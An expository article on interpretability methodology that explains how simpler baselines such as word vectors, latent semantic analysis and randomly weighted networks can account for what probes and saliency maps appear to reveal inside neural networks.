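# Separating semantic abstraction in neural networks from correlations that simpler methods also recover

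## What a simpler explanation is and how it is tested

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, its weights, which a training procedure adjusts until the program does well on examples. A language model is a neural network trained on text to predict the next word or word fragment (a token). As a network processes an input, it computes intermediate lists of numbers, called activations, layer by layer. Nobody designs the activations or can tell what they stand for by looking at them. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks, often claim that a network represents a concept (a place, a date, an emotion, the truth of a statement) because they can recover that concept from the activations. But things much simpler than a concept can make the recovery succeed.

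In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) ran the names of 39,585 places around the world through Llama-2, a family of language models from Meta, and recorded the activations at the last token of each name. They then fitted a simple formula to predict each place's latitude and longitude from those activations. On places not used in the fitting, the formula accounted for 88% of the variation in coordinates with the smallest Llama-2 model and 91% with the largest. They took this as evidence that language models learn more than "an enormous collection of superficial statistics".

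Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, repeated the exercise on the same places without a language model. Each word in a name got a fixed list of 300 numbers, computed once from the words that appear near it in a large body of text, and Barenholtz averaged the lists for the words in the name. The same kind of formula, fitted to these averages, accounted for 47% to 54% of the variation in latitude, against 88% for the smallest Llama-2 on the same test places. So about half the variation in latitude can be recovered without a network processing the name. The rest of Llama-2's score might come from a map, a more detailed table of word associations, or both, and these possibilities can't be distinguished from the score alone.

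### Probes and scores

The fitted formula in both experiments is a probe, a simple model trained to predict a property of the input from a network's activations. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant. Gurnee and Tegmark chose the weights W that minimise

‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖²

where A holds the activations for all the training places and Y their true coordinates. The term with λ penalises large weights, which makes it harder for the probe to fit accidents of the training places. The network itself stays fixed throughout. Many researchers prefer linear probes because a linear formula can do little work of its own, so that its success says more about the activations.

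A held-out test scores the probe on items not used to train it. For a quantity such as latitude, the usual score is R-squared, which is 1 minus the probe's total squared error divided by the total squared error of always predicting the average. A perfect probe scores 1, one that does no better than predicting the average scores 0, and one that does worse scores below 0. For yes-or-no properties, many studies report the AUC, the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen positive example a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance level, and a perfect probe has an AUC of 1.

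A probe's score means little on its own. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, a review of the method, imagines a probe that scores 87.8 and asks whether that is high or low. The answer depends on a baseline, meaning a simpler method given the same task, and on some idea of the best possible score. Even then, a good score shows only that a property can be decoded. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability, accept probes as a way to establish that information is present or to suggest hypotheses, but not as proof that a network relies on the information. They also warn that a low score may mean the probe is too weak to find information that is there.

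### Five rival explanations

A probe's success has at least five possible explanations other than the network having built a concept. Each explanation predicts the result of a different comparison.

1. The input text already gives the property away. A classifier that sees only the letters or words of the input should then do about as well as the probe.
2. Fixed word associations carry the property. A probe on static word vectors, which have one entry per word whatever the context, should then do about as well.
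3. An untrained network of the same design yields the property. The same probe should then succeed on a network with random weights.
4. The probe, or another fitted tool, learned the property from its own training labels. It should then also fit labels that mean nothing, or fail on whole groups of items missing from its training.
5. The information is present, but the network does not use it. Removing the information from the activations should then leave the network's output unchanged.

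Explanation 1 requires no knowledge of the world beyond the probe's training set. For example, Gurnee and Tegmark's data includes the American place name "Iowa's Dallas County". A classifier trained on the names and coordinates of a few other Iowa counties can place this one from the word "Iowa's".

Explanation 2 draws on a large body of text, but only in compressed form. Co-occurrence is how often two words appear near each other. Since common words turn up near everything, methods for making word vectors compare the observed rate for words i and j with the rate expected if they were scattered independently, roughly log[P(i,j) / (P(i)P(j))]. GloVe and Word2Vec, two methods that Barenholtz used, compress such statistics into a short vector for each word, as does the older latent semantic analysis. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada,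 Korchinski and colleagues (2026) explain why coordinates can still be recovered after this compression. They assume that the co-occurrence of two places, adjusted for how common each name is, depends only on the distance between them. For evenly spaced items, they prove that each main component of the vectors then varies like a wave across the map. Slow waves separate distant regions, faster ones separate neighbours, and a linear probe can add the waves together to recover a coordinate. By the same mathematics, the vectors for the twelve months form a circle. When Karkada and colleagues deleted every sentence in which two months co-occur, the circle remained in vectors of moderate length, because many other words also vary with the time of year.

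Whether this debunks a claim about representation is debatable. Location shapes word statistics, so a vector that captures those statistics also captures something about location. Fixed vectors are also a weak model of what word associations can do, because *sharp* has the same vector in *a sharp pain* and *a sharp suit*. Barenholtz therefore treats their score as a minimum for what associations supply, and does not conclude that language models lack internal models of the world.

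Explanation 3 is plausible because random weights scramble the input without erasing it, and the probe can learn from labelled examples to undo some of the scrambling. Belinkov cites several studies that trained probes on randomised networks and found a good deal of decodable information in them.

Gurnee and Tegmark themselves describe a clear case of explanation 4. Suppose the network's activations have a separate direction for membership of each country and contain no other information about place. A probe can weight each country's direction by that country's latitude. It would then place every city at the centre of its country and score highly, but the map would be in the probe, which learned it from the coordinates in its training data. Probes can also memorise. The probes on Llama-2 had between 4,096 and 8,192 weights for each coordinate. Researchers use control tasks, in which the labels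 are random, to measure how much such a probe can memorise.

Explanation 5 is possible because researchers train the probe after the network, and the probe's training doesn't depend on what the network does with its activations. Belinkov describes an experiment by Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, who trained networks on data in which a linguistic property had the same value in every example, so that the property could not help with the task. Probes could still learn to predict the property from the activations. Whether the network uses the information matters a great deal for the claim that it has a concept of danger, but not for an engineer who wants an alarm for dangerous behaviour and only needs the information to be present.

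The five explanations do not exclude one another. A probe may get half its score from spelling and a little more from memorising, so a study that rules out one explanation has not ruled out the others.

### What would count as a concept

It would be unfair to keep proposing rivals without saying what would defeat them. Lovering and Pavlick, in *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks* (2022), start from five conditions that the philosopher Jerry Fodor placed on concepts. Concepts act as causes and effects in the mind. They apply to things in the world. They combine into thoughts and into more complex concepts, which inherit their content from the parts. Many of them are learned, and different people can share the same one. Lovering and Pavlick leave learning aside, since few doubt that networks learn, and turn the rest into four tests:

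- Grounded: the system's answers change with the features of the world that define the concept, and not with incidental ones.
- Token of a type: a single fixed detector finds the concept in whatever combination it occurs.
- Modular: one can remove the concept from a combination and leave the other parts intact.
- Causal: removing the concept changes the system's answers in the way one would expect.

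The tests used five image networks and artificial pictures in 18 classes with made-up names. Each class combined a layout, a shape and a stroke. For example, a "dax" was a horizontal arrangement of ovals with clean edges. The networks classified about 98% of the pictures correctly. When 99% of the training pictures in a class also shared a colour, networks pretrained on large image collections still classified about 75% correctly on pictures whose colour no longer matched their class, where chance was 5.6%. A layout detector trained on three classes that differed only in layout was right about 75% of the time on combinations absent from its training data, and it did better after more varied training.

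To remove a concept, Lovering and Pavlick found the direction w in the activations that best separated its instances, and subtracted from each activation vector h the part lying along it:

h′ = h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w

After they removed layout in this way, detectors mostly could not find it but could still find shape and stroke. That is roughly what modularity requires, although the removal did some damage to the other parts when training was narrow. In the causal test, removing layout should have reduced the networks to chance at telling one layout from another, but all five stayed far above chance. The classifier that named the pictures must have used some other part of the activations than the part where the detectors found layout, which is an example of explanation 5 in a controlled setting. The subtraction method may be at fault, because it removes only one linear direction, and removing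 more of them damaged everything at once. Lovering and Pavlick therefore leave the causal question open, and they regard all four tests as necessary but not sufficient for having a concept.

Results like these are hard to reduce to a yes-or-no verdict. The researchers describe their 75% pass mark as arbitrary, and the networks cleared it more easily in some conditions than in others. Semantic abstraction is also a matter of degree. It means that a network has, and uses, a representation that tracks what an input is about across changes of wording. Such a representation may survive a change of synonym but fail when a passage never names its subject, or handle both but fail in another language. The network may also rely on it for only some outputs. According to the studies that Barez and colleagues review, features tied to particular tokens and surface statistics form first, and abstract features,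 including ones that span languages, form later, so a network partway through training has some of each.

### Floors, ceilings and headroom

If abstraction comes in degrees, a comparison with a baseline should yield a quantity. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes one. The floor is the best score anyone could reach from a declared set of simple inputs, such as the spelling of a name. The ceiling is the best score anyone could reach from everything the network received. Headroom is the gap between them, and only inside that gap can a probe show that a network has gone beyond the simple inputs. For a target T, simple inputs O and full input I, the definitions in terms of R-squared are

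floor = 1 − E[Var(T | O)] / Var(T)

ceiling = 1 − E[Var(T | I)] / Var(T)

Here Var(T) is the variance of the target and E[Var(T | O)] is the average variance left over once one knows O. The normalised score is the share of the headroom that the probe recovers:

U = (probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

In an invented example, a probe scores 0.80, the floor is 0.60 and the ceiling is 0.90, so U = 0.20 / 0.30, or about 0.67. With a floor of 0.78, the same score would give a U of only 0.17. A probe that scores below the floor has a negative U. Garg probed scGPT, a network trained on gene activity in single cells, for a measure that depends on how much a gene's activity varies from cell to cell. The probe scored 0.81 on one dataset and 0.57 on another, but the floors were 0.60 and 0.13, and it recovered similar shares of the headroom, 57% and 52%.

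Headroom can shrink to zero, and then even a high probe score is not evidence of anything beyond the simple inputs. Garg studies how this happens in small networks trained to combine the results of several scientific studies. The network receives each study's result and its sampling variance σᵢ², the noise due to limited data, but not τ², the amount by which the true effects differ from study to study. The probe's target is the logarithm of the studies' total precision, log Σ 1/(σᵢ² + τ²), and the simple inputs are the sampling variances. The probe can beat the floor only if the network estimates τ² from the scatter of the results.

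Suppose that the sampling variances are far larger than τ². The hidden quantity then hardly affects the target, the variances alone predict it, and the floor rises to meet the ceiling. Garg calls this weak target sensitivity. Weak identification is the case in which the target may depend strongly on τ² but the results are too noisy to reveal it, so that the full input helps little and the ceiling sinks towards the floor. With Z for the hidden variable and X for the additional evidence about it, Garg proves a bound for each case:

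headroom ≤ E[L(O)² Var(Z | O)] / Var(T)

headroom ≤ M² MI(X; Z | O) / (2 Var(T))

L(O) is the steepest rate at which the target changes with Z, and M is the most that Z can change the target. MI is mutual information, here the information X adds about Z beyond what O already provides.

When Garg moved the largest of these networks to noisier studies, the probe's score fell from 0.64 to 0.40 and the network's prediction error rose twelvefold. The noisier data contained less to find, and the activations still held about the same share of it: the ceiling fell from 0.82 to 0.47, the floor rose only from 0.01 to 0.09, and U went from 0.78 to 0.82. Without the ceiling and floor, the lower score and higher error would suggest that the network's internal representation had broken down.

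The value of U depends on the choice of floor. A single linear probe on a network trained to play the board game Othello gets a U of 0.33, 0.24 or −0.30, depending on how much information about the moves the simple inputs include. Researchers who choose the floor after seeing the probe's score can therefore choose one that supports the conclusion they want. Garg asks researchers to state the target, the simple inputs and the full input before they look at any probe scores, and to report a series of increasingly rich floors when no single one is obviously right.

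U has other weaknesses. Outside artificial tasks, researchers must estimate the floor by fitting classifiers to the simple inputs, and if the classifiers miss something, the floor is too low and U is too high. The definition is also hard to apply to place names, because the spelling of a name in principle contains the whole input. The floor is then whatever the chosen classifiers can learn from spelling with the probe's training data. Garg cannot estimate the ceiling for language models and sets it to 1, which can only lower a positive U. When the floor is close to the ceiling, small changes in accuracy have a large effect on U. With a floor of 0.97 and a ceiling of 1, one extra percentage point of accuracy changes U by about 0.33. A high U also does not rule out explanation 3, since a network with random weights may beat a floor of simple inputs too. Nor does it rule out explanation 5, because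 U does not test whether the network uses the information the probe finds.

For the latitude puzzle, if the floor is 0.54 (the better of the two word-vector scores), the probe score is Llama-2's 0.88 and the ceiling is 1, then U is 0.74, a substantial advantage. Barenholtz asks what kind of advantage a model has, as well as how large it is. Llama-2 might sort places by country and region, as word associations already do, but more accurately. Or it might hold a different type of structure, which would let a probe locate places even in a part of the world missing from the probe's training data.

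## What word counts alone recover: latent semantic analysis and word vectors

The fixed word vectors that recovered about half the variation in latitude come from a line of methods first used to search documents. One of these methods, latent semantic analysis (LSA), compresses a table of word counts so that a search for "physician" can also find pages that only mention a "doctor". Landauer and Dumais (1997), in *A Solution to Plato's Problem*, proposed the same compression as a theory of how people learn what words mean. Plato's problem is that people know more than their experience seems to have taught them. American seventh graders, for example, learn 10 to 15 words a day, mostly by reading. Yet when researchers test children on the words in a passage before and after they read it, the gains add up to fewer than three words a day. Landauer and Dumais suggested that children learn the other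 words from passages that do not contain them.

### How latent semantic analysis works

LSA turns a collection of text into word vectors in five steps:

1. Count how often each word occurs in each passage. This gives a table A with a row for every word and a column for every passage.
2. Weight the counts. Landauer and Dumais replaced each count with ln(1 + count) and divided it by the word's entropy, −Σ p log p, where p is the share of the word's occurrences that fall in a given passage. A word spread evenly over many passages has high entropy and does little to tell them apart, so it gets less weight.
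3. Decompose the table. Singular value decomposition writes A as UΣVᵀ, a sum of components. Each component pairs a pattern across words with a pattern across passages, and its singular value measures its strength.
4. Truncate: keep the strongest components, often about 300, and drop the rest.
5. Compare words by the cosine of the angle between their vectors, cos(u, v) = u·v / (‖u‖‖v‖). It is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.

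Three tiny documents are enough to see what truncation does: {doctor, hospital}, {physician, hospital} and {guitar, concert}. The example leaves out the weighting.

| Word | Raw counts | After keeping two components |
|---|---|---|
| doctor | (1, 0, 0) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) |
| physician | (0, 1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) |
| hospital | (1, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 0) |
| guitar | (0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 1) |
| concert | (0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 1) |

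"Doctor" and "physician" never occur together, so their raw cosine is 0. The decomposition has three components. The strongest, with singular value √3, covers the two medical documents together, in the pattern (1, 1, 0). The next, with singular value √2, covers the music document. The weakest, with singular value 1, contrasts the two medical documents, in the pattern (1, −1, 0). Keeping only the two strongest components removes this contrast, which was the only difference between "doctor" and "physician", so their cosine becomes 1. This happens because both medical documents contain "hospital". If the second document were {physician, clinic}, all three components would be equally strong, and the counts would provide no basis for joining the two words.

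In this example, compression also raises the cosine between "doctor" and "hospital" from 0.71 to 1, so the vectors no longer distinguish a person from a building. More text and more components preserve more of these distinctions, but a high cosine still often means only that two words belong to the same topic.

Discarding information can improve a measurement. Landauer and Dumais give the example of three houses whose distances from one another are estimated as 5, 5 and 8 units. If the houses turn out to stand on one straight road, the two shorter distances must add up to the longest, so a sensible correction is 4.5, 4.5 and 9. Fitting many noisy word similarities into a limited number of dimensions likewise uses each similarity to correct the others.

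### Synonyms, cities and dangerous animals

Landauer and Dumais applied LSA to 4.6 million words from an encyclopedia for young students and tested it on 80 synonym questions from the TOEFL, an English test for foreign applicants to American colleges. LSA's answer to each question was whichever of the four options had the highest cosine with the given word. It got 64.4% right, compared with 64.5% for the average applicant. After a correction for guessing, LSA scored 52.5%, against 16% for the same weighted table without truncation and 13% with only two or three components. Direct co-occurrence is therefore a poor guide to synonyms, and most of LSA's score came from the truncation. Landauer and Dumais found the best number of components by trying many on the test itself, though a fairly broad range around 300 did nearly as well.

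To find out where the knowledge came from, they replaced test words with nonsense words, then separately varied how many passages contained those words and how much other text LSA received. Both affected how well LSA learned the words. From a formula fitted to these results, they estimated that reading one more paragraph would teach a simulated seventh grader 0.05 words through direct exposure and 0.15 words that weren't in the paragraph. At 50 paragraphs a day, that is about ten words a day, close to the rate for real children. The match depends on several estimates about children's reading, but it shows that indirect learning could be large enough to account for the vocabulary growth that direct exposure doesn't explain.

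Word use can reveal synonyms and, less obviously, something about where cities are. Louwerse and Zwaan (2009), in *Language Encodes Geographical Information*, ran LSA on articles from three American newspapers and computed the cosine between every pair of 50 large US cities. They then used multidimensional scaling, which arranges items on a flat surface so that similar ones lie close together. The maps correlated with the true one at 0.53 for the *Wall Street Journal*, 0.43 for the *Los Angeles Times* and 0.28 for the *New York Times*. Twenty-eight students in Memphis, who marked the same cities on a nearly blank sheet, scored 0.56 on this measure. But these overall scores understate the students' advantage. Their correlations were about 0.8 for both longitude and latitude, against 0.61 and 0.32 for the best newspaper.

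These maps were made without coordinates, so their geography cannot have come from a fitted probe. For the same reason, the method cannot tell north from south or east from west. Louwerse and Zwaan also worried that shared state names might make cities in the same state appear closer together, because newspaper articles often open with a city and its state. They therefore counted how often city names occur within four or five words of each other in a trillion words of web text. The resulting map had a correlation of 0.32 but required about 250,000 times as much text as LSA.

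A single cosine cannot show that two things are alike in one respect and different in another. Grand, Blank and colleagues (2022), in *Semantic projection recovers rich human knowledge of multiple object features*, addressed this by defining a line through the space of GloVe vectors for each feature. For size, they subtracted each of the vectors for "small", "little" and "tiny" from each of those for "large", "big" and "huge", and averaged the nine differences. An animal's size score is the dot product of its vector with this average. Danger is scored the same way, using a line from "safe" to "dangerous". In an example from the McGovern Institute's *What words can convey* (2022), dolphins and tigers score close together on size but far apart on danger.

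Grand and colleagues compared such scores with people's ratings in 52 combinations of a category and a feature, including size, danger, cost and wetness. The median correlation was 0.47. The correlation was highest for first names ordered by gender, at 0.94, and was −0.15 for cities ordered by cost. Disagreement among the raters does not explain the failures, because the median reliability of the ratings was 0.94. Projecting onto the words at only one end of a line gave a median correlation of 0.06, so both ends were necessary. The scores again used no ratings, although someone had to choose the words that define each line.

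### Word2Vec, GloVe and analogies

LSA counts words per passage. Word2Vec and GloVe use a window that moves along the text and covers a few words on either side of each word. Word2Vec adjusts its vectors step by step, drawing together those of words that share a window and pushing unrelated ones apart. GloVe fits vectors whose dot products approximate the logarithms of the co-occurrence counts. Word2Vec looks quite unlike LSA, but Karkada and colleagues build on an earlier result that it ends up doing nearly the same thing, which is to decompose a table and keep the strongest components. The table compares each pair of words with chance:

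M(i,j) = (P(i,j) − P(i)P(j)) / ½(P(i,j) + P(i)P(j))

P(i,j) is the probability that words i and j appear in the same window, and P(i) and P(j) are their individual frequencies. M roughly equals the logarithm of the pair's observed rate divided by the rate expected by chance, and it is positive for pairs that appear together more often than that.

This logarithm helps explain the best-known property of word vectors, that "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". Suppose that being royal multiplies a word's chance of appearing near "throne", and that being male or female multiplies its chance of appearing near "beard" or "dress". Logarithms turn multiplication into addition. In an invented example with only those three neighbours, "king" might have the values (2, 1, 0), "man" (0, 1, 0), "woman" (0, 0, 1) and "queen" (2, 0, 1). Then king − man + woman = (2, 0, 1), which is the vector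 for "queen". Korchinski, Karkada, Bahri and Wyart proved a general version in 2025 for attributes that vary nearly independently of one another. Analogies still work after deleting every sentence that contains both words of a pair such as "king" and "queen", because the pattern comes from the words' relations to the rest of the vocabulary.

### Why months form a circle

Karkada and colleagues extend the argument from yes-or-no attributes, such as royalty and gender, to continuous ones, such as time of year, date and position on a map. The symmetry in their title is the assumption that the association between two words depends only on how far apart the things they name are in time or space. For example, January and March are as strongly associated as August and October, and each row of the 12-by-12 table of associations between months is the row above it shifted by one place.

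Waves are what one gets from decomposing such a table. Shifting a wave gives a mixture of the sine and cosine of the same frequency, so multiplying the table by a wave changes its size but not its frequency. The sine and cosine at each frequency are equally strong, and the vector for a month at position x is, up to a constant factor,

(a₁ cos k₁x, a₁ sin k₁x, a₂ cos k₂x, a₂ sin k₂x, …)

The first pair goes through one cycle a year and traces a circle. In Wikipedia, association falls off roughly exponentially with the interval, as exp(−Δx/σ), and for that case the theory gives the size of each wave:

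aₙ = √(2σ / (1 + σ²kₙ²))

Fast waves have large kₙ and therefore small amplitudes, which is why the two main components show a clean circle and further components add only ripples. Because historical years do not wrap around, the same reasoning yields an open, bent curve for them. On a map the waves run in two directions, so the vectors lie on a curved sheet.

The proofs for evenly spaced items assume word vectors long enough to hold the whole table, and they include an upper limit on the error of a linear probe that reads positions from the r strongest components. The limit on the squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/r for a timeline but only to 1/√r for a map, so halving it takes twice as many components for a timeline and four times as many for a map. The probe can therefore recover rough positions from a few components but needs many more for precise ones. There is no exact solution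 for the 48 contiguous American states, which are not evenly spaced, so the researchers computed the expected patterns numerically, using a decay rate chosen by eye. The patterns in real word vectors looked similar.

Real text deviates from the symmetry in instructive ways. The curve of years has kinks around the two world wars, about which Wikipedia has a great many articles. The theory also predicts the relative sizes of the waves better than their absolute sizes. To explain why the circle of months survives the deletion of all co-occurrences between months, the researchers let the time of year t influence the whole vocabulary. A word i that peaks at time tᵢ occurs with probability

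P(i | t) = P(i)(1 + g(t − tᵢ))

where g is highest at zero. "Ski" peaks in winter and "beach" in summer. Averaged over the year, the association between any two such words depends only on the distance between their peaks, which yields the symmetry without assuming it. And when many words are seasonal, deleting the 144 entries for pairs of months barely changes the main components. As a check, Karkada and colleagues kept only the twelve months and ten strongly seasonal words, with the links between months removed. The months still fell into a circle. When they used the number words "one" to "seventeen" in place of the seasonal words, it did not form.

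These proofs do not cover language models, for which Karkada and colleagues show only a resemblance. In Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, months lie on a circle and years on a bent curve of the predicted kind, and the main patterns across the states vary slowly over the map. Some of the structure is related to spelling. Gemma processes digits separately, so 1735, 1835 and 1935 get similar activations, and the strongest pattern across the states distinguishes names of two tokens, such as "West Virginia". The researchers left that pattern out of their comparison. The resemblance also does not establish that co-occurrence produced the circle in Gemma, because any system that learned the order of the months well, by any means, might arrange them in a circle.

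### Does a statistical origin rule out a concept?

If co-occurrence does produce these structures in language models, one could argue that they are not concepts at all. A table of word vectors contains the circle of months without using it, and nobody thinks the table understands the calendar. Text also reflects what people write about, which is not the same as how things are. In Louwerse and Zwaan's newspapers, how often a city was mentioned correlated with its population at between 0.61 and 0.85. Mentions are therefore a useful proxy for population, but they would overestimate the population of a small famous city. *Reconstructing Maps from Text* (Avery, Goldstone and Jones, 2020) calls it surprising that models of this kind can reproduce maps at all, given that they have no link to perception. *Spatial representations without spatial computations* (2022) concludes from similar experiments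 that a geographical map does not strictly require any spatial computation.

The main problem with this argument is that a representation's origin does not determine what it represents. In the model of seasonal words, the months co-occur as they do because the time of year affects what people write. Compressing the counts recovers that hidden cause, which is a fact about the world. Many people also learned the order of the months, or the location of Omaha, from hearing and reading words. If a representation learned from word statistics could not be a concept, much human knowledge would be in question too.

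Some evidence suggests that people do rely on such statistics. The Memphis students' estimates of city populations correlated at 0.67 to 0.69 with the number of newspaper mentions, but at only 0.51 with the actual populations. Fame could explain both the mentions and the estimates, so this is weak evidence that the students learned from word frequency itself. *Representing Spatial Structure Through Maps and Language* (2012), which recovered the layout of Middle-earth from the text of *The Lord of the Rings*, concludes that people's mental maps may come from language, perception or both. Evelina Fedorenko, who worked on the size and danger scales, told the McGovern Institute that co-occurrence is a powerful source of learning about things one has never perceived. Landauer and Dumais offered a cautious reading of their results, that text contains much of the information needed for a vocabulary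 test, and a radical one, that something like LSA underlies human learning in general. The TOEFL score supports the cautious reading but is only compatible with the radical one.

Showing that a structure came from co-occurrence therefore doesn't show that it isn't a concept. But if word counts are enough to produce a circle, finding the circle in a language model is no evidence that the model has anything beyond word counts. Better evidence would come from cases where the facts and the usual associations disagree. Barenholtz suggests testing items whose described location or date differs from what one would expect from their names. How the network uses the structure also matters. Karkada and colleagues cite studies in which language models use wave-like representations to do arithmetic on cyclic quantities, such as working out which month comes five months after November. A model that calculates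 with the circle has something the table of vectors lacks, even if both circles have the same origin.

### What fixed vectors leave out

Averaging fixed vectors discards word order, so "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" get the same vector. LSA also ignores order within a passage, and Landauer and Dumais doubted that it could account for grammar in its existing form. Losing word order may be less of a handicap than it sounds, since language models pretrained on shuffled sentences still do well on many standard tests. Fixed vectors also can't separate the meanings of an ambiguous word. Karkada and colleagues had to leave out "May" when they computed the main components of the month vectors, because its single vector mixes the month with the verb. When the prompt made clear that the month was meant, Gemma's representations of the months formed a circle that became more regular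 from layer to layer.

Fixed vectors also cannot represent how words combine. The averaged vector for "not dangerous" contains everything associated with "dangerous", and the one for "New Mexico" everything associated with "Mexico". Llama-2 outperforms averaged vectors on place names partly because it identifies which place the whole name refers to.

A network that reads words in context could in principle go beyond co-occurrence, and one can watch for this during training. Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models*, trained small networks from scratch on transcripts of conversations with young children, which include notes on what was happening at the time. Every word had two unrelated tokens, one for use in the notes and one for use in speech, so that the network had to learn that the "book" in a scene and the "book" in a sentence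 go together. The researchers then measured how much a matching scene helped the network to predict the spoken word, averaging

log [P(word | matching scene) / P(word | mismatched scene)]

over 100 common nouns. They call this quantity the grounding information gain. To see whether co-occurrence could explain it, they counted the stretches of 512 training tokens that contained both versions of each noun, and tested how well the logarithm of that count predicted which nouns had gained most.

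In Transformers, the design behind most current language models, and Mamba-2, a newer alternative, co-occurrence predicted the gain sharply better as early training progressed. Later the prediction got worse while the gain kept growing. In an LSTM, an older design that compresses everything it has read into a running summary, co-occurrence predicted the small gains increasingly well, but they hardly grew. Wu and colleagues conclude that the later progress in Transformers and Mamba-2 depends on something richer than co-occurrence.

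That conclusion goes somewhat further than the measurement supports. The count predicts differences in gain between nouns, but a network that had memorised all 100 pairs, rare and common, would have a large gain on every noun and little relation between gain and count. The result does rule out a simple account in which a noun's gain stays tied to how often its two versions co-occurred.

Switching off parts of the network gives stronger evidence of what it does. In a Transformer, attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to the current one. Wu and colleagues looked for heads that carried information mainly from the noun in the scene to the position just before the spoken noun, and found them mostly in the middle layers. After 20,000 training steps, switching off these heads raised the network's average surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave the correct word,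 from 4.77 to 5.62. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen heads barely changed it (4.76). So the network uses information from the scene to predict the word, which no table of fixed vectors can do. The scene is itself written in words, though, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the task can be seen as linking one symbol to another. When they replaced the written scenes with photographs, the network's gain again kept growing after its relation to co-occurrence had weakened, but the effect was smaller.

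## Explanations drawn from untrained networks: saliency maps and a random BERT

Researchers can repeat an analysis on word vectors to see how much of a finding remains without a network that reads words in context, and on a network with random weights to see how much remains without training. If the random network gives much the same result, the finding can't depend on anything the trained network learned.

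This comparison became well known through saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a network's decision. The simplest kind uses the gradient. If S(x) is the score a network gives to the class "bird" for an image x, the map shows ∂S/∂xᵢ for each pixel i, which is the rate at which the score changes as that pixel changes. Gradient maps look noisy, so researchers have invented many variants, several of which produce much cleaner pictures.

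### Two randomisation tests

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether saliency maps depend on the network at all. In the first test, they randomised a trained network's weights layer by layer, from output to input, and recomputed the maps at each step. In the second, they trained a new network on shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them, then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels. The networks included Inception v3, which classifies photographs, and smaller classifiers of handwritten digits and pictures of clothing.

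| Method | How it makes the map | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Takes the rate of change of the class score at each pixel | Passes |
| GradCAM | Finds the regions of the last convolutional layer that raise the class score | Passes |
| Gradient × input, integrated gradients | Multiplies gradients by pixel values | Mixed |
| Guided backpropagation | Computes the gradient backwards through the layers and sets negative values to zero on the way | Fails |
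| Guided GradCAM | Multiplies the GradCAM and guided backpropagation maps | Fails |

The mixed result shows that a visual check can mislead. After Adebayo and colleagues randomised several blocks of Inception v3, a bird was still visible in its integrated-gradients map. Yet the signs of the map's values, which distinguish evidence for the class from evidence against it, had lost their relation to those in the original map almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. The bird remains visible because these methods multiply the gradient by the image. For a handwritten digit on a background of zeros, the product is zero everywhere outside the digit, whatever the gradient is.

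Guided backpropagation fails for a related reason. Adebayo and colleagues compare its maps to the output of an edge detector, a classical image-processing tool that marks sharp changes in brightness and involves no training. To see how a network can act like one, they analysed a network with a single 3×3 filter w. The network applies the filter at every position, sets negative results to zero and adds up the rest. The gradient at pixel (i, j) is then

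∂S/∂xᵢⱼ = Σₖ Σₗ aᵢ₊ₖ,ⱼ₊ₗ wₖₗ

where k and l run from −1 to 1, and a is 1 where the filter's result is positive and 0 elsewhere. In a uniform patch of the image, all nine values of a are the same, so every pixel has the same gradient. Near an edge some are 1 and others 0, and the gradient changes. The edge therefore shows up in the map even if the weights are random. Adebayo and colleagues only suggest that something similar happens in deeper networks, but they also cite a theoretical analysis by Nie and colleagues, in which guided backpropagation partly reconstructs the input image.

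A map of edges can look like a very good explanation of a classifier's output, and would look just as good if the classifier were broken, because edges often coincide with the object it should rely on. Suppose someone assigned diagnoses to CT scans at random and trained a network on them. If the map were the same as for a network trained on the real diagnoses, it could not be explaining how scans relate to diagnoses.

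### Objections to the tests

A method might also fail the comparison with an untrained network because both networks really respond to the same part of the image. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that a handwritten digit is the only thing in its picture, so a correct map for either network may simply show the digit. They therefore made tasks in which the right answer depends on only part of the image. In one, they joined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and fine-tuned a network to name whichever object belonged to the first of two groups, here the espresso. Guided backpropagation highlighted only the espresso for the fine-tuned network and both photographs for an untrained one. It also passed the comparison on digits when the task was to detect whether the lower half was missing.

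These results refute the claim that guided backpropagation ignores the weights altogether. However, the maps of a trained and a random network may still look alike for an ordinary photograph of one centred object. Yona and Greenfeld accept that an explanation should depend on the model, but doubt that the test can distinguish good methods from bad ones.

How researchers measure similarity matters as well. A common measure is SSIM, the structural similarity index, which includes the factor

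(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_AB is the covariance of maps A and B within a small patch, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances and C is a small constant. Two patches of independent noise have a covariance of about zero, which gives a similarity close to zero. As Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, observe, a method that ignored the network and returned fresh noise each time would therefore get an almost perfect result. Gradients in deep networks resemble noise, which may be part of the reason why gradient maps pass.

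Binder and colleagues also question whether a faithful map should change much when layers are randomised. Randomising from the top leaves the lower layers intact, and the layers above cannot use anything these ignore. Strong activations in the lower layers also tend to dominate the random layers. Suppose two groups contain the same number of activations, and every activation in one is at least ten times as large as any in the other. By their theorem, the weaker group's total contribution to a random unit exceeds a positive total from the stronger group with a probability of at most about 3%. In networks with skip connections, which carry activations around a layer unchanged, randomising one layer may hardly affect the output, in which case an accurate explanation should hardly change either.

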